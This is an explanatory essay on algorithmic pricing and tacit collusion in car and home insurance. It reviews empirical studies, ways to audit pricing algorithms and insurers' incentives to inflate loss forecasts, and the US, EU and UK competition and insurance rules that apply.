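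Brown and MacKay estimate that unequal repricing raised the five retailers' average price by 5% and their profits by 10%. These figures are predictions from a model fitted to the data, and the retailers' prices may also differ because of costs or brand. MacKay has since called the wider effect "algorithmic coercion" (WTOP, *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more*, 2026).

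Insurers also reprice at different speeds, particularly in the US, where one may hold an approved rate for a year while a rival's new filing takes effect. The slower insurer then has less reason to file a low rate if it expects the faster one to respond. This mechanism is easier to imagine in insurance than the behaviour of the Q-learning algorithms, because it needs neither a secret agreement nor a learned punishment. But in the UK, insurers see only delayed averages, so the faster insurer may not notice the slower one's price change.

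### Amazon sellers, landlords and advertising

Pricing software can also lower prices. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers cut their prices by 17% when they started using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by almost 10%. The software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a seller that adopted such a strategy eventually raised both its competitors' prices and the market price by 11.4%. The resulting price cycles were still rare, even though Musolff sampled only products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

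The sequence matters more for insurance than the percentages. Software that undercuts rivals hurts its users when every competitor has it, which gives vendors a reason to sell software that competes less aggressively. On UK comparison websites, far more than six insurers usually compete for each driver, so an insurer using a resetting strategy would probably lose sales without getting rivals to follow.

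*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses data from 2005 to 2019 on which US management companies had adopted pricing software. Adopters' rents followed the market more closely, falling further in downturns and rising further in recoveries. A model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit fitted the data better than the alternative, and in that model the software adds an average of $25 a month to the rent of each home. The concern, as in the lawsuits over RealPage and MultiPlan, is that competitors share a vendor. The finding is about prices, so it can't show whether landlords agreed to anything.

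Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, show that coordination can benefit customers. When searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort, algorithms that choose both prices and advertising bids can learn to bid less for advertising, and the lower costs bring prices below the competitive level. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes data from nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches that fit this prediction. The same could apply to insurers that bid for search advertising, but algorithms can't bid down commissions to comparison websites, which are set by contract.

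### Why the same study is hard to do in insurance

An insurer's margin is harder to calculate than a petrol station's because it depends on a forecast of losses, whereas wholesale petrol prices are public. In the earlier example, insurer A charges £500 when its expected loss is £300 and its other costs are £100, so its margin is £100. A researcher who underestimated the expected loss by 10% would calculate a margin of £130, an error almost as large as the whole effect of adoption in Germany.

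Researchers could use US rate filings to see when each insurer changed its rating model. But Boomhower and colleagues, who used such filings to study wildfire pricing, still needed an outside company's estimate of each house's expected loss. A study of algorithms would also have no local monopolies for comparison, because insurers sell across whole states. In Britain, a researcher might infer adoption of algorithmic pricing from job adverts, as the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* does for the US economy. Adverts show what skills an insurer wants, but that is weak evidence of how it sets premiums.

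### Reading the code and questioning the algorithm

If market data are inconclusive, a regulator can examine the algorithm itself. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes levels of access that range from having the code, the training data and the full price history to having much less. In between, the regulator can query a frozen copy of the algorithm, either through legally required disclosure or in a test environment.

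Reading the code works best for software that follows written rules. Clark and Ershov point out that an algorithm's pricing rules, unlike those of human colluders, are in its code, so an authority could ban the harmful ones. A written rule that matches a rival's price cut within an hour would be easy to find, but a neural network that had learned to do the same would contain only numerical weights, with no written rule to find.

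Insurance adds a difficulty because the premium combines a risk model with a demand model, and the margin can be hidden in either. If an insurer's risk model overpredicts losses by £20 for a group of drivers, the code will show a loss forecast that is £20 higher and no extra margin. Checking whether the £20 is an honest error requires claims data.

An auditor can query a frozen algorithm to find what it would charge in each market situation. With two insurers and two prices, there are four situations, and the algorithms' preferred prices in each lead to exactly one next situation. The auditor can draw the situations as points and the moves between them as arrows. Suppose insurers A and B both charge £500 if they charged the same price last year, and both charge £480 if they didn't. The arrow from "both £500" leads back to "both £500". If A alone cuts its price to £480, the arrows lead to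 "both £480" and then back to "both £500".

This looks like punishment and forgiveness, the pattern that economists look for when they force a price cut. But A earns £112,000 over two years by cutting its price, £72,000 in the year of the cut and £40,000 in the next, and would have earned only £100,000 by staying at £500. The threat of punishment therefore doesn't explain why A keeps its price high. An auditor has to calculate the profits as well as follow the arrows.

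A real insurer has trillions of possible customer profiles, so an auditor could test only a sample. The frozen copy would also not reflect later retraining or managers' manual changes. The hardest problem is that insurers have an innocent reason to respond to a rival's price cut. If several rivals quote less for a driver, they may know she is safer than she appears, and an insurer worried about the winner's curse should lower its own estimate of her risk, and so its price. An auditor could not distinguish this response from retaliation in a test environment.

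### Auditing a seller's own data

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that does not require the pricing algorithm's code. The auditor uses the data the algorithm collected to check whether the seller passed up a more profitable price. Economists call the profit it gave up "regret".

In the years when A and B both charged £500, A earned £50,000 a year. At £480, with B still at £500, it would have earned £72,000, so its regret is £22,000 a year. An algorithm that responds well to market conditions would bring its regret close to zero over time. A's regret stays at £22,000, so A fails the audit. A can't defend itself by arguing that B would have retaliated, because the calculation holds B's prices fixed. An insurer would also fail the audit if it kept its price at £500 only because it had never learned what £480 would earn.

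One version of the regret calculation compares the seller's total profit with what it would have earned from the best single price throughout. A rival can manipulate algorithms that pass this version into charging high prices, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025). A stricter version makes a separate comparison for each price the seller used. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), if two sellers both have no regret under this version, they end up at competitive prices because threats cannot work between them.

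The auditor needs to know how many policies A would have sold at £480, and can find out only if A sometimes charged that price. A UK insurer that runs price tests may have this data, but an American insurer that has to base its filed rates on risk can't vary them at random.

A bigger problem is that a seller can pass the audit by overstating its costs, as Hartline and colleagues found in the 2025 paper. A's true technical price is £400. If it were £455, A would earn £22,500 a year at either price, so charging £500 would leave no regret. To pass, A therefore has to overstate its expected loss by £55, claiming £355 instead of £300. Hartline and colleagues suggest that courts could limit claimed costs to a reasonable range for the industry. Costs are harder to check in insurance than in most industries, because an expected loss is a forecast rather than an amount on an invoice.

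The auditor could compare the forecast with A's claims. But if claims per policy have a standard deviation of £2,000, the average for A's 500 drivers has a standard error of £89, so a year's data could not expose an exaggeration of £55. The auditor would need about 5,300 policies for £55 to equal two standard errors.

An honest insurer can also fail the audit. Suppose each of the 400 extra drivers whom A would win at £480 costs £55 more than its model predicts. The extra cost is £22,000, which equals the regret that the auditor calculated, so A was right not to cut its price. But A never insured those drivers, so it has no claims data to prove this. A careful insurer that feared the winner's curse and a colluding one with a false forecast could both claim the £55, and the auditor would have to accept both claims or reject both.

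### Why high prices can be lawful

In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, explains that courts read this as requiring an agreement, and usually want evidence that the firms communicated. The judge Richard Posner wrote that the law forbids sellers from agreeing not to compete, but does not require them to compete. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, did not think parallel pricing was desirable, but could not see how a court would, in practice, order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

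Harrington concluded in 2018 that collusion by algorithms without human involvement doesn't violate section 1, and proposed a way to make it illegal. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a law review article, argues that courts can apply existing law to it. It reasons that experts can test the rules an algorithm follows, which addresses the problem of proof, and that a court can order a firm to stop using a particular algorithm without setting its prices, which addresses Breyer's problem of remedy. The second point is strong, but the first is weaker in insurance because every test described above needs a reliable figure for expected loss.

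Using the same software as a rival is not enough to prove an agreement either. In August 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*. The court found that, without other evidence of an agreement, the hotels' independent decisions to use the software were not a conspiracy. The MultiPlan plaintiffs have got further because they allege more, including that the vendor told insurers about each other's practices.

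Antitrust law also does not cover the effect that Brown and MacKay describe, since nobody colludes. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that this harm needs its own response. The Brookings article suggests limiting how often firms may change prices, or barring them from basing prices on rivals' prices. Insurance regulation already does some of this for other reasons. Rate approval slows repricing in many US states, and UK insurers get only delayed averages from comparison websites. Conjeaud and colleagues propose randomly varying when algorithms update their prices, which made coordination harder in their simulations.

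### New state laws

The consulting firm Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* (2026) highlights two new state laws, California's AB 325 and New York's S. 7882. The New York law covers software that coordinates residential rents, so it does not affect insurers.

AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in all industries. These are methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It also reduces the detail plaintiffs must provide at the start of a case. It does not cover insurers whose separate algorithms have learned to keep prices high.

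California voters removed home and car insurers' exemption from the state's antitrust laws with Proposition 103 in 1988, so AB 325 probably applies to them. That makes it riskier for Californian insurers to follow one vendor's premiums, which weakens their incentive to coordinate through a vendor. Proposition 103 still lets insurers pool data on past claims, which helps keep customers' reporting honest. The Israeli insurer that Cohen studied could not see new customers' claims with other insurers, and some of those customers left out past accidents. A law that deterred insurers from sharing claims records would bring that problem back.

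### European and UK competition rules

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms break the law if they knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation, even without a formal deal. The law still lets them observe their rivals and adapt independently, so two algorithms that learn to coordinate with no contact between their owners are probably lawful in the EU too. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a firm as responsible for its algorithm's conduct, as it would be for an employee's, which means an insurer can't escape liability for an unlawful arrangement by blaming its software.

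UK competition law has the same basic structure. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) accepts that advanced AI systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without any human intending it. It cites more theories and simulations than real-world studies, which are essentially those on German petrol and online sellers. Unlike US courts, the CMA can impose remedies after a market investigation without finding that any firm broke the law. In 2014 it decided to use this power to ban contracts that stopped car insurers from offering lower prices outside a comparison website. The ban made price cuts more rewarding, which worked against coordination regardless of what caused the coordination.

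European authorities also have to decide which data insurers may share. In 2022 the Commission accepted commitments from Insurance Ireland, a trade association whose members pooled claims data to detect fraud and undeclared claims. The Commission was concerned that the association shut some competitors out. Wider access should help new insurers price risk and make it harder for customers to hide past claims by switching to them. As with the pooled loss averages in the US, each insurer still chooses its own margin.

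### Rate approval in the United States

American states generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In prior-approval states, an insurer needs the regulator's approval before using a new rate. In others, it may file the rate and start charging it immediately.

Prior approval limits how high a coordinated price can go and stops insurers from quickly punishing a rival's price cut. But published filings can make coordination easier by letting each insurer see exactly what its rivals charge. A slow, public commitment to a rate can also weaken competition in the way Brown and MacKay describe, because the next insurer to file can respond to it. On balance, prior approval probably benefits customers where regulators examine profit margins closely, but its net effect is less clear where they approve most filings with little scrutiny.

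The review also changes insurers' incentives to report honestly. If the regulator allows a premium that covers expected losses and a fair profit, an insurer gains by forecasting high losses, and the same inflated £355 would satisfy both a rate reviewer and a collusion auditor. Regulators can check forecasts for a whole state against later claims within a few years, but they mostly can't do this for a class of 500 drivers. Policyholders' incentives to report small losses depend on the claim surcharge, so prior approval affects them only if the regulator limits that surcharge.

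In the EU, by contrast, the Solvency II directive of 2009 generally bars member states from requiring prior approval of premiums, so insurers can reprice quickly and rivals have no public rate filings to read.

### Charging loyal customers more

Price optimisation in US insurance means adjusting a premium for reasons other than cost, such as a customer's reluctance to shop around. In 2015 the NAIC, the association of state regulators, recommended against basing premiums on how strongly individual customers respond to price or how likely they are to shop around. Similarly, UK rules in force since January 2022 bar home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one.

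Both rules make it more expensive for an insurer to undercut its rival, because it has to give the lower price to customers who would have stayed anyway. In the earlier example of insurers A and B, 800 of the 1,000 drivers shop around, and each insurer has 100 who never do. The table compares the two situations when both insurers initially charge £500.

| | A may charge loyal drivers more | A must charge everyone the same |
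| --- | --- | --- |
| A's gain in the first year from cutting to £480 | £24,000 | £22,000 |
| A's yearly loss once B does the same | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Years of B's response that cancel the gain | 3 | Just over 2 |

With one price for everyone, an insurer earns less from a price cut and loses more in a price war, so the threat of a price war deters cuts more strongly. The difference is modest here, but it works against the rule's purpose. If A and B compete, the rule lowers the loyal drivers' premium from £500 to £480. If the rule helps A and B to stay at £500, the loyal drivers gain nothing, and the other 800 drivers pay £20 more.

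The Financial Conduct Authority found that loyal customers no longer face the same penalty, but this does not show whether prices for new and renewing customers met at a lower or a higher level. Motor premiums rose steeply in the two years after the rule began, but so did repair costs. Separating the rule's effect from that of repair costs requires the same estimates of expected loss that a study of pricing algorithms would need.

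Customers hide fewer losses when their premiums are lower, so the rule slightly strengthens loyal customers' incentive to report losses if it lowers their premiums. It weakens that incentive for new customers who lost their discounts. The rule also reduces the reward for switching insurers every year, which gives drivers fewer occasions to leave a past accident off a new application.

The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, took a milder approach. In a 2023 statement on differential pricing, it warned insurers that repeatedly raising premiums at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost can be unfair to customers. National supervisors apply the statement case by case, so insurers can still undercut each other more easily than under the UK rule.

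### Rules on insurers' use of AI

Under the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, state regulators expect insurers that use AI to have a written programme for governing it, test it for errors and unfair discrimination, and take responsibility for systems they buy from vendors. About half the states have adopted the bulletin. Colorado went further with a 2021 law against unfair discrimination through external data and algorithms. The state first applied the law to life insurers and later extended it to car and health insurers.

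In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those used in car or home insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to insurers' other AI systems, including the need for records, explanations and human oversight.

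None of these rules deals with coordination. Fairness testing will not reveal that every customer pays £20 too much, because a uniform markup treats everyone alike. The rules help against collusion mainly through the records they produce. An insurer that logs each quote, the loss forecast behind it and the model version used has most of what Hartline's audit requires. Recording forecasts before anyone suspects collusion also makes them harder to inflate later. However, the cost of compliance may push small insurers towards the same few vendors, and shared software makes coordination easier.

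The effect of explanation rules on honest reporting depends on what insurers have to explain. A customer who knows how much a claim will add to her premium can work out which losses to hide, while one who has to guess may hide more or fewer than is in her financial interest. Explaining why the insurer flagged a claim as suspicious is riskier, because it helps dishonest claimants avoid the same warning sign next time, even though it also lets honest ones correct mistakes.
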